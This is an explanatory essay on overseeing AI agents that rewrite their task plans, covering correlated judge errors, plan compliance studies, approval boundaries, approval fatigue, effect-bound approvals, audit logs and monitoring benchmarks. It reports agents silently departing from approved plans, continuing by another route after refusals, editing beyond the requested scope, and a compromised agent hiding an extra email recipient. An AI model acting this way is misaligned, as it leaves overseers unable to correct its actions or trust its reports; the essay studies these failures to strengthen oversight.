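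If a reviewer rejects a plan and the planner keeps submitting new versions, each version is another chance for the reviewer to miss a flaw, so the one that passes may still be flawed.

### Errors that checkers share

The 33% figure assumes that the verdicts are independent. If all 20 attempts contain the same error, the checker will probably judge them all alike, and the chance of a false acceptance stays close to 2%. Shared errors can therefore make retrying less dangerous. But they increase the risk when several checkers judge one result, because a second checker helps only if it can catch what the first one missed.

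Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes when they judge which of two responses is better. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as this number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges built from five small open models had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their correlation was 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. For two judges that each err 8% of the time, a correlation of 0.56 raises the chance that both are wrong from 0.64% to about 4.8%.

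Choosing models from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues also found that the leading models they tested shared more errors, but errors were almost as correlated between models from the same company (0.40) as between models from different companies (0.42). Adding weaker models to a group of six leading ones doubled the independent information, but the larger group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models alone.

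A human reviewer has more to add than a second model does. Shi and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.41 between people and models, compared with 0.60 between two models. On 12.7% of questions, a group of three people was right and the model was wrong. However, the researchers' methods for choosing between the human and model answers did no better on average than the better of the two sources alone. People also corrected fewer of the model's errors when the model had already filled in the subtasks, as is usually the case when someone reviews an agent's task tree.

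### Errors that subtasks share

Leaves can also share errors, and the effect depends on how the decomposition combines the leaves. When every leaf is necessary, as with writing, testing and releasing a repair, shared errors don't make it more likely that something goes wrong. They do harm when the leaves support the same conclusion and the supervisor counts them as independent evidence.

In the invoice example, the probability that the mail service was at fault was 30% before any investigation. Suppose three subtasks each produce a finding that is four times as likely if the mail service is at fault as if it isn't. If the findings are independent, they raise the probability to 96%. But if all three come from the same log entry, they count as one finding, and the probability is only 63%. Each subtask may report its finding correctly, and the supervisor may check each one without noticing that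 they share a source.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, consider a plan in which AI agents do most of the research on whether the next generation of AI is safe. They argue that treating related evidence as independent could mislead people about the safety of AI systems. Suppose the agents write ten papers, each with evidence that the next model isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. The papers would be very reassuring if their evidence were independent, but they could all fail together if they rely on the same wrong theory of how models behave. Agents that share training data and weights are especially likely to produce such papers, and human reviewers with the same biases may miss the connection.

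Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing methods of supervision by subtask, including iterated amplification, can't yet deal with tasks like safety assessment. These methods rely on the answers being easy to combine, as they are in a deductive argument, where correct steps lead to a correct conclusion. In a safety assessment, each subtask returns a probability, and nobody can combine the probabilities properly without knowing how their uncertainties are related. The decomposition can therefore be unsound even when every subtask is answered correctly. The methods also require a person to judge each subtask correctly, but experts may still disagree about some of them, such as how relevant an experiment is.

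They add that training makes the remaining errors harder to find. A model trained on human approval learns to avoid the mistakes reviewers notice, so most of the mistakes it still makes are ones reviewers overlook. Retrying has a similar effect, but here the selection happens before the agent starts its task.

The argument is theoretical, and it applies most strongly to tasks without a clear test of success. The company with the duplicate invoices will eventually learn whether the duplicates have stopped. Until then, replanning can spread one mistake through much of the tree. If the agent misreads the mail log, every split it writes afterwards will depend on that error. The test with a late confirmation may well pass, because the repair handles late confirmations correctly even if they never caused the duplicates. A fixed plan can also contain a wrong assumption, but the supervisor can look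 for it before the agent begins.

### Whether a fixed plan gives real control

A critic could object that fixed plans don't solve these problems because the control they offer is only apparent. Approving a plan constrains the agent only if the agent follows it, and Oota and colleagues found that agents given a plan as text usually didn't. *From Plan to Action*, by Liu and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence, with 21,120 runs across four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small) and eight variations of the plan, including removing it entirely.

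| Variation | Effect on the number of issues solved |
|---|---|
| Standard plan: find the code, reproduce the bug, patch it, validate the patch | Baseline |
| No plan | Fewer with every model |
| No reproduction phase | Fewer with every model |
| No validation phase | Far fewer with GPT-5 mini, slightly fewer with DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests run at the start and end | Slightly fewer with GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, a larger drop with the DeepSeek models |
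| A summary of changes added at the end | Little change, except for a large drop with DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patch before reproduction | Moderately fewer with GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, almost no change with DeepSeek-V3 |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | More with every model |

To measure compliance, they used ordinary code to assign each action to a phase. On a sample of 320 actions, the code agreed almost perfectly with two human annotators. The compliance score combines the share of planned phases that appear in the run (C), the share that first appear in the right order (O), and the share of all phases in the run or plan that belong to the plan (F):

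compliance = (C × O × F)^(1/3)

For example, suppose an agent reproduces the bug before finding the relevant code, then patches and validates as planned. It has C = 1, O = 3/4 and F = 1, for a score of 0.91.

Several results support the critic. With no plan, Devstral-small still mostly went through the four standard phases, presumably because of its training. When the plan left out the reproduction phase, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still reproduced the bug in some runs. When the plan put patching before reproduction, Devstral-small still tended to reproduce the bug first. A supervisor who edited the plan in any of these ways would have misjudged what the agent was going to do.

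Liu and colleagues conclude that strict compliance with the plan is "neither necessary nor always beneficial". Compliance was significantly higher in successful runs with Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but not with the other two models. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. Across the four models, the agents solved 96 issues without a plan that they had failed to solve with the standard one. Chance explains most of these, but 31 remained after the researchers excluded issues with inconsistent results. In the cases they inspected, the agent with the plan had written a faulty test to reproduce the bug, as instructed, then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test.

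If a supervisor approves a poor plan, an agent that follows it may do worse than one with no plan. Part of the harm from incomplete plans is technical, since DeepSeek-R1 produced malformed tool calls in 349 runs when the plan left out reproduction. GPT-5 mini's losses without the validation phase are stronger evidence that missing steps do harm, because it normally used that phase to catch and correct bad patches.

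The critic's case is strongest against plans that exist only as text. A harness can enforce the order of the steps, and even reminders improved results, which suggests that some agents lose track of the plan instead of rejecting it. A fixed plan also gives the supervisor a stable standard to check against. The code used by Liu and colleagues can detect a skipped phase because the expected phases don't change, whereas an agent that may rewrite its plan at any time can make the plan match whatever it does. With a fixed plan, the supervisor can therefore control the order and general type of the steps, but much of what happens within each step is left to the executor.

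### Stated revisions and silent changes

An agent that keeps its old plan can still change course without telling anyone. In the invoice example, the executor might find nothing in the billing database and start changing the mail service while the task on its list is still "find the code in the billing service". The supervisor would see an approved plan and steady progress. If the agent replaced the list first, the supervisor would know that it had abandoned the billing theory and which service it meant to change next. The supervisor can also check whether the agent's later actions match the revised plan.

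Changes that an agent doesn't report are hard to find afterwards. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight language models could identify important decisions that an agent hadn't pointed out to its user. In one test, the researchers planted five changes in each of 100 software projects, all of which contradicted the project's documentation but passed its existing tests. For example, a program meant to count only exact matches as correct might accept answers with a similar meaning. The models could read both the code and the documentation, but none scored above 0.73 out of 1 on any measure of how well it found or explained the changes, and some scored below 0.3.

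The second test used real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitors read the session up to that point and had to identify the decision that needed checking. The best scores on the three measures ranged from 0.52 to 0.61, even with a method that organised the evidence for the monitors. Experienced human reviewers might do better, but they would have to read the same long records.

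Neither test compares stated revisions with silent changes, so the advantage of a stated revision is still an inference. That advantage also depends on the agent describing its new plan accurately and then following it. Even when the description is accurate, the reason for the revision may not be recorded. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The supervisor would still learn that the agent had switched from the billing service to the mail service, and could ask for the two copies of the invoice before letting the agent change anything.

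## Keeping a changing plan open to review

When an agent rebuilds its task tree during a run, a review at the start can't cover everything it will do. A supervisor can still approve the first plan, help revise it, set rules for which changes need a new approval, and check the record afterwards. Each method catches some problems the others miss, but all depend on how carefully people read what the agent shows them.

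### Approving the plan before the run

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people can improve an agent's plan by editing it before the agent starts. In the study, 248 participants supervised an agent that used GPT-3.5 to carry out six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent's first plan was correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and correct each action during the run, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

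The table shows how often the agent completed each task correctly. The researchers rated the original plans from 1 to 5.

| Task | Rating of the original plan | No involvement | Editing the plan | Correcting actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
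| Change an alarm | 5 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing helped most with the currency task, which required two transactions. The plan put both in one step, but the software could carry out only one action per step, so the unedited plan always failed. Participants could fix this by splitting the step, but most didn't, and success rose by only 10 to 13 percentage points. The original plan for the alarm task was already correct, and success was 20 points lower among people who could only edit the plan than among those with no involvement. Across all six tasks, editing lowered the average plan rating from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7. Participants deleted steps 394 times and added them only 183 times, which may explain some of the damage.

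Correcting the agent's actions made the clearest difference on the trip task, where success rose from 6% to 23%. The plan for that task was correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, a mistake that no review of the plan could have caught. Plans with the top rating still led to a wrong result about a third of the time (235 of 717 cases). The differences in average success across all six tasks were not statistically significant.

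Editing also didn't make people better at judging which plans to trust. He and colleagues counted a participant's trust as calibrated if they trusted a plan with the top rating or distrusted a plan with any lower rating. About half of the judgements met this standard, whether or not people could edit the plan. In the currency task, 80% to 89% of the participants who couldn't edit the plan trusted it, even though it failed every time. The measure is too harsh for the credit card task. Most people trusted that plan too, which counted as a mistake because the plan was rated 3, but it worked in 72% to 78% of cases without any editing.

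Current agents write better plans than GPT-3.5 did, so editing is less necessary, but the remaining flaws may be harder to notice. The currency task is also a poor test of whether people can recognise a bad approach, because someone could fully understand the task and still overlook the rule of one action per step.

People who know the system may do better than paid volunteers, but they also take shortcuts. In interviews reported in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, experienced developers often put a lot of work into drafting a plan with the agent. Several later used that plan as evidence of what the agent had done instead of reading all its code. This is risky unless the harness enforces the plan, because agents often don't follow a plan they receive as text.

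Requiring approval of a plan in advance is still an easy way to correct a wrong goal or an unsuitable approach. But it takes time, can make a good plan worse, and doesn't cover anything the agent adds later.

### Editing the plan during the run

In the six-task experiment, nobody could change the plan once the agent had started. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction in a system for scientific researchers. The plan appears inside the researcher's own document as a list of steps, each assigned to either the agent or the researcher. The researcher can run one step, correct its result, run it again, or rewrite the steps that follow. For example, if the agent misses important papers in a search, the researcher can add them before the agent writes its summary.

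In the invoice example, the supervisor could take over the first step and compare the two copies of an invoice, perhaps because the customer had emailed them. The agent would then plan its next steps from the result, and the supervisor could judge those steps by the same evidence.

Feng and colleagues compared Cocoa with a chat-based assistant in a laboratory study with 16 researchers. Cocoa gave them more control over the agent and was just as easy to use. Seven researchers then used it in their own work for a week and valued dividing the steps between themselves and the agent. Both studies were small and examined how well people can steer an agent, but people who find an agent easy to steer may still not notice when it makes mistakes.

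Joint editing can also limit how much of a plan changes at once. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that rewrites only the part of a plan the user selects. The software gives the planner that part and the information that flows into and out of it, then lists the subtasks the planner added or removed. This leaves the supervisor less to recheck, but the planner can't see the rest of the plan, so it may repeat or undo work that belongs to another branch.

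All of this requires someone to be present. The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* rarely watched their agents work, partly because they assigned small tasks that finished quickly. One developer found that correcting an agent didn't get it back on track, so it was better to stop it and start again with a new prompt. Joint editing suits a task with a few important decisions and an expert who wants to make them, but it is little help for a run that lasts all night.

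### Asking again at a boundary

A supervisor who can't follow the whole run can decide beforehand which changes require a new approval. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that nobody can authorise everything at the start, because new subgoals appear during the run and the agent has to replan. But the supervisor can fix the limits of the task and let the agent change its steps within them. For the invoice repair, the rule might look like this:

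| | Fixed by the supervisor | Left to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Customers receive each invoice once, and Friday's invoices go out on time | How to find and repair the cause |
| Permissions | The agent may read the data, logs and code of all three services, but may edit only a test copy of the billing service | What to read, in what order, and how to write the repair |
| Irreversible actions | Releasing code, emailing customers and deleting logs each need approval | Any action that the agent can undo |

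The supervisor can withdraw a faulty release, but not the invoices it has already sent, so the rule treats a release as irreversible.

Under this rule, the agent can respond to the empty search in the billing database without asking anyone. It drops the four remaining billing steps, compares the two copies of an invoice and reads the mail service's log. It must stop before editing the mail service, because its permission covers only billing. It can then show the supervisor the matching invoice numbers and the log entry with two attempts to send. If the supervisor agrees, the agent can try several ways of attaching an identifier to each message without asking again. It stops a second time before the release. The supervisor answers two questions however often the agent rewrites its steps, whereas reviewing every version of a ten-step plan could mean reading 55 steps.

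The rule also has to protect subtasks that the agent might drop, such as the test with a late confirmation. The supervisor couldn't have listed this test at the start, but can require it when granting permission to edit the mail service. The best way to enforce the requirement is for the software to block the release until the test has passed. Then the agent can't release the change even if it deletes the test from its plan. It could still write a test that is too easy, so the supervisor has to look at the test as well as its result.

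Ordinary code can enforce the permissions and the list of irreversible actions, but it can't determine whether a new plan still serves the goal. To check this, the verifier in *Task-State Governance* compares the agent's results with a contract that the user can edit. If a user postpones a meeting by one day, for example, the calendar entry and the announcement have to change, but a flight booking must stay the same. The agent may revise its plan freely as long as its results meet the contract. The system also tells the user whether each action is reversible, irreversible or "compensatable", meaning that a further action can make up for it.

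In an automated test with 36 tasks, agents using this system met their contracts more often than agents that worked from a plan, but needed more computation. In a separate experiment, 37 people used both this system and a conversational agent. The researchers replayed recorded runs so that the outcomes were the same in both. Participants felt more able to recover from errors with the contract and trusted the system more. The higher trust is hard to interpret because the agent's work was no better.

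Developers seem to want boundaries of this kind. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Among those who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had requested, 59% wanted a check-in whenever the agent departed from its original plan, compared with 34% of the others. That stricter rule would interrupt the invoice agent after its first search, when changing the plan is clearly right, whereas a boundary around permissions and effects would let it continue.

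### Approval fatigue and overreach

A boundary rule works only if people think about the permission requests it produces. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permission requests, only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. The paper also cites a figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless, but several interviewees described clicking through prompts because there were too many to read.

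Approval prompts are nevertheless one of the most common safeguards. Wang and colleagues found them in 15 of 21 commercial and open-source agent systems, and note that a single request to reorganise some code can produce dozens of prompts. Users can stop the interruptions by choosing "always allow", but this widens the agent's permissions, and nothing narrows them later. In the invoice repair, permission to edit the mail service should therefore end when that subtask ends.

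Developers who review their agents' code closely don't necessarily review the agents' actions closely. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who closely reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of other developers. That difference could easily be chance. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

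In the survey, developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without close review, so their approvals offered the least protection where the agents acted most independently. The survey relies on self-reports and can't establish causation, but it suggests that warnings and training won't be enough.

In an experiment by Yan, described by Salerno and colleagues, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Writing rules in advance blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review it. Participants had mostly set their rules to "ask", which sent the decisions back to them during the run, and people explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. This is the best evidence against the boundary rule for the invoice repair. That rule may still do better than those in the experiment, because people answer only two questions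 and get evidence with each, but nobody has tested it.

An agent can also do more than it was asked without breaking any rule. One of the practitioners gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others. Another found that an agent with full permissions had created extra files and edited the project's introductory document. In the invoice example, an agent with permission to edit the mail service might also tidy up the settings for password emails. A boundary on permissions would not catch this, but a contract would if someone had thought beforehand to require that the delivery of other messages stay the same.

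Refusals can be just as ambiguous. A third practitioner refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued in another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. A supervisor could then tell the invoice agent not to switch off repeated sending by any method, instead of refusing one command and hoping that the agent infers the reason.

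A well-written boundary leaves the supervisor with a few important decisions and lets the agent adapt in between. It takes work to write, and it delays the agent whenever the agent has to wait for the supervisor. The boundary doesn't protect against harmful changes that nobody thought to exclude, or against a supervisor who approves changes without reading them.

### Tying an approval to its effect

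A careful supervisor can still approve the wrong thing if the request is misleading, for example because "release the change" now refers to a different service. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, propose that people approve the exact action instead of the agent's description of it. European payment rules already do something similar by making the code that confirms an online payment valid only for the amount and recipient the payer saw.

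Their system puts a separate program, called a gateway, between the agent and its tools. An approval goes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, such as sending an email.
2. The gateway converts the call into a standard form that includes every argument.
3. The gateway shows the approver a card based on this form, with the agent's own explanation in a box marked as untrusted.
4. The approver's phone signs a digital fingerprint of the action.
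5. The gateway carries out the stored action, once.

An approval of this kind remains valid when the agent rewrites the plan, as long as the action stays the same. Suppose the supervisor has approved releasing a particular version of the code to the mail service. The agent can rename the step or move it to another branch of the plan without asking again. If it changes a line of the code, the version is different and it needs a new approval, even if the step's wording stays the same.

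Kodathala and colleagues tested the idea with 15 language models as approvers. In one case, a user asked for a report to go to their boss, and a compromised agent added a hidden copy to an outside address. All 15 models approved the email when they read the agent's description, which left out the copy, but refused it when they saw the gateway's card. The card raised the share of attacks caught in this test from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a placeholder in the test materials.

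No people took part, so the results don't show how often a tired supervisor would notice the hidden copy. In simulations of a human approver, a compromised agent that sent large numbers of requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. Showing the card on a separate phone had no measurable advantage over a trusted confirmation screen on the agent's own machine, so a simpler version may be enough for many purposes.

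Software changes are harder to describe on a card than payments. An amount and a recipient describe a payment almost completely, but the effect of a release depends on everything in the code, so a supervisor can see the exact version on the card without knowing what it will do. Osprey, the particle accelerator system, deals with this by showing operators the generated code. Wu and colleagues found some support for giving people something concrete to inspect. Developers who looked at line-by-line comparisons of code changes were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to secrets.

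Effect-bound approval ensures that the action taken is the one the supervisor approved. To use it, developers have to build the gateway and describe every consequential tool in a standard form. It doesn't protect against a supervisor who knowingly approves a harmful action, or against rules that allow an action without approval.

### Recording what changed and why

Most revisions inside a boundary will never reach the supervisor as a question, so they need to appear in a record. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* describes one such record for its coding agent, Codex. The agent writes an "ExecPlan", a document that it must keep up to date as it works. A list of steps with times shows its progress. Other sections contain unexpected findings with short pieces of evidence, every decision with the reason for it, and a comparison of the result with the original purpose. Whenever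 the agent revises the plan, it also has to add a note at the end about what changed and why. In the invoice repair, an entry in the decision log might read:

- Decision: stop work on the billing service and investigate the mail service.
- Reason: both copies have the same invoice number, so billing created only one invoice.
- Evidence: the two copies, attached.

A supervisor could check this entry in a minute. Without it, they would have to work out from the tool calls why the agent had stopped looking into billing.

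The same instructions tell the agent not to ask the user for next steps and to resolve ambiguities on its own. OpenAI says a very similar document enabled Codex to work for more than seven hours from a single prompt. The log therefore records the reasons for the agent's decisions without giving anyone a chance to stop them. Developers would also need a boundary rule to protect the live mail service.

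The agent writes its own log, so it can leave something out or give a wrong reason. It also updates the plan as it works, so the version the supervisor approved may be lost unless the software saves old versions. If the agent deletes a step it never carried out, the final plan can look complete to someone judging the run.

Plover, another system for agents that operate ordinary applications, prevents part of this problem. *Task-State Governance* reports that Plover lets users revise the remaining steps but keeps completed steps as a permanent history. Plover's developers tested how well such a plan supports repairs by having the first author step in after 26 failed runs, which improved 23 of them. They present this result as an upper limit, since few users know the system as well as its author.

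A permanent history stops the agent from changing its account later, but the account may have been wrong from the start. The harness should therefore record the tool calls itself and link them to the steps in the plan. This record shows what the agent did, but not whether the applications are now in the right state.

The biggest weakness of records is that people often don't read them. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% of respondents wanted lasting records or audit logs, but 42.1% said they sometimes reduced or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited their agents' actions. Discouraging unnecessary changes to a plan would shorten the log, but a long run will still produce more than most people want to read.

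### Finding the decisions that need a person

A model can search the record for decisions that a person should check. Sun and colleagues' tests on hidden changes and later user complaints are two of the three parts of a benchmark called AgentMonBench. For the third, the researchers removed 484 requirements from the documents of 100 software projects and left the code unchanged. The monitor had to notice where the code did something important that the document no longer specified. This resembles cases where a plan leaves a question open and the agent settles it without telling anyone. For example, if a document doesn't say how to score unanswered questions in an exam, the programmer's choice can change who comes first.

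The researchers also organise the evidence in what they call an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. Ordinary code builds the graph without a language model. The graph connects each request in the record of an agent's run with the actions that followed and the agent's response, and groups these by task. Every item links to its source. In the invoice example, the graph would put the request to fix the billing service next to the agent's edits in the mail service, even if thousands of lines separated them in the record.

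Averaging the results over the eight models gives the following scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Test | What the monitor had to do | Without the graph | With the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing requirements | Identify the missing requirement | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| | Find the relevant code | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Hidden changes | Explain what had changed | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| | Find the changed lines | 0.41 | 0.56 |
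| Later user complaints | Identify the decision to check | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| | Cite at least one correct piece of evidence | 0.51 | 0.56 |

The graph helped in all six rows, but in the first two tests it improved finding the problem more than understanding it. For hidden changes, the score for finding the lines rose by 0.15, while the score for explaining the change rose by only 0.03. A supervisor who knows the project could still benefit, because they may understand a change as soon as they see the right lines. However, the monitor will only report a change if it also identifies it as important.

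Long runs are the hardest to monitor. Sun and colleagues divided the records of real coding sessions into three groups by length and examined three of the models more closely. Without the graph, these models cited a correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest records but only 42% of the longest. The graph raised the rate for the longest records by about 11 points, still well below the rate for the shortest. An agent that replans often will tend to produce long records, so monitors are likely to do worst on the runs that most need monitoring.

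The researchers also built the graph into Codex, with reviews at three points in a run. The first looks for important choices that the plan leaves open. The second checks whether a change to the plan needs more testing, a message to the user or the user's approval. The third checks whether the evidence supports the agent's conclusions. In one case, a program failed and the agent switched to a slower method, which also changed how the experiment generated its random numbers. The review detected the side effect, reported it to the user and restored the original procedure.

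Codex disclosed the main problem in all five cases when it had these reviews and in none when it didn't. The researchers chose the cases to represent known kinds of problem, so the results don't show how many other problems the reviews would miss or how often they would interrupt needlessly. Given the benchmark scores, a supervisor should use such a monitor to decide what to read first. A person still needs to check irreversible actions when the monitor reports nothing.
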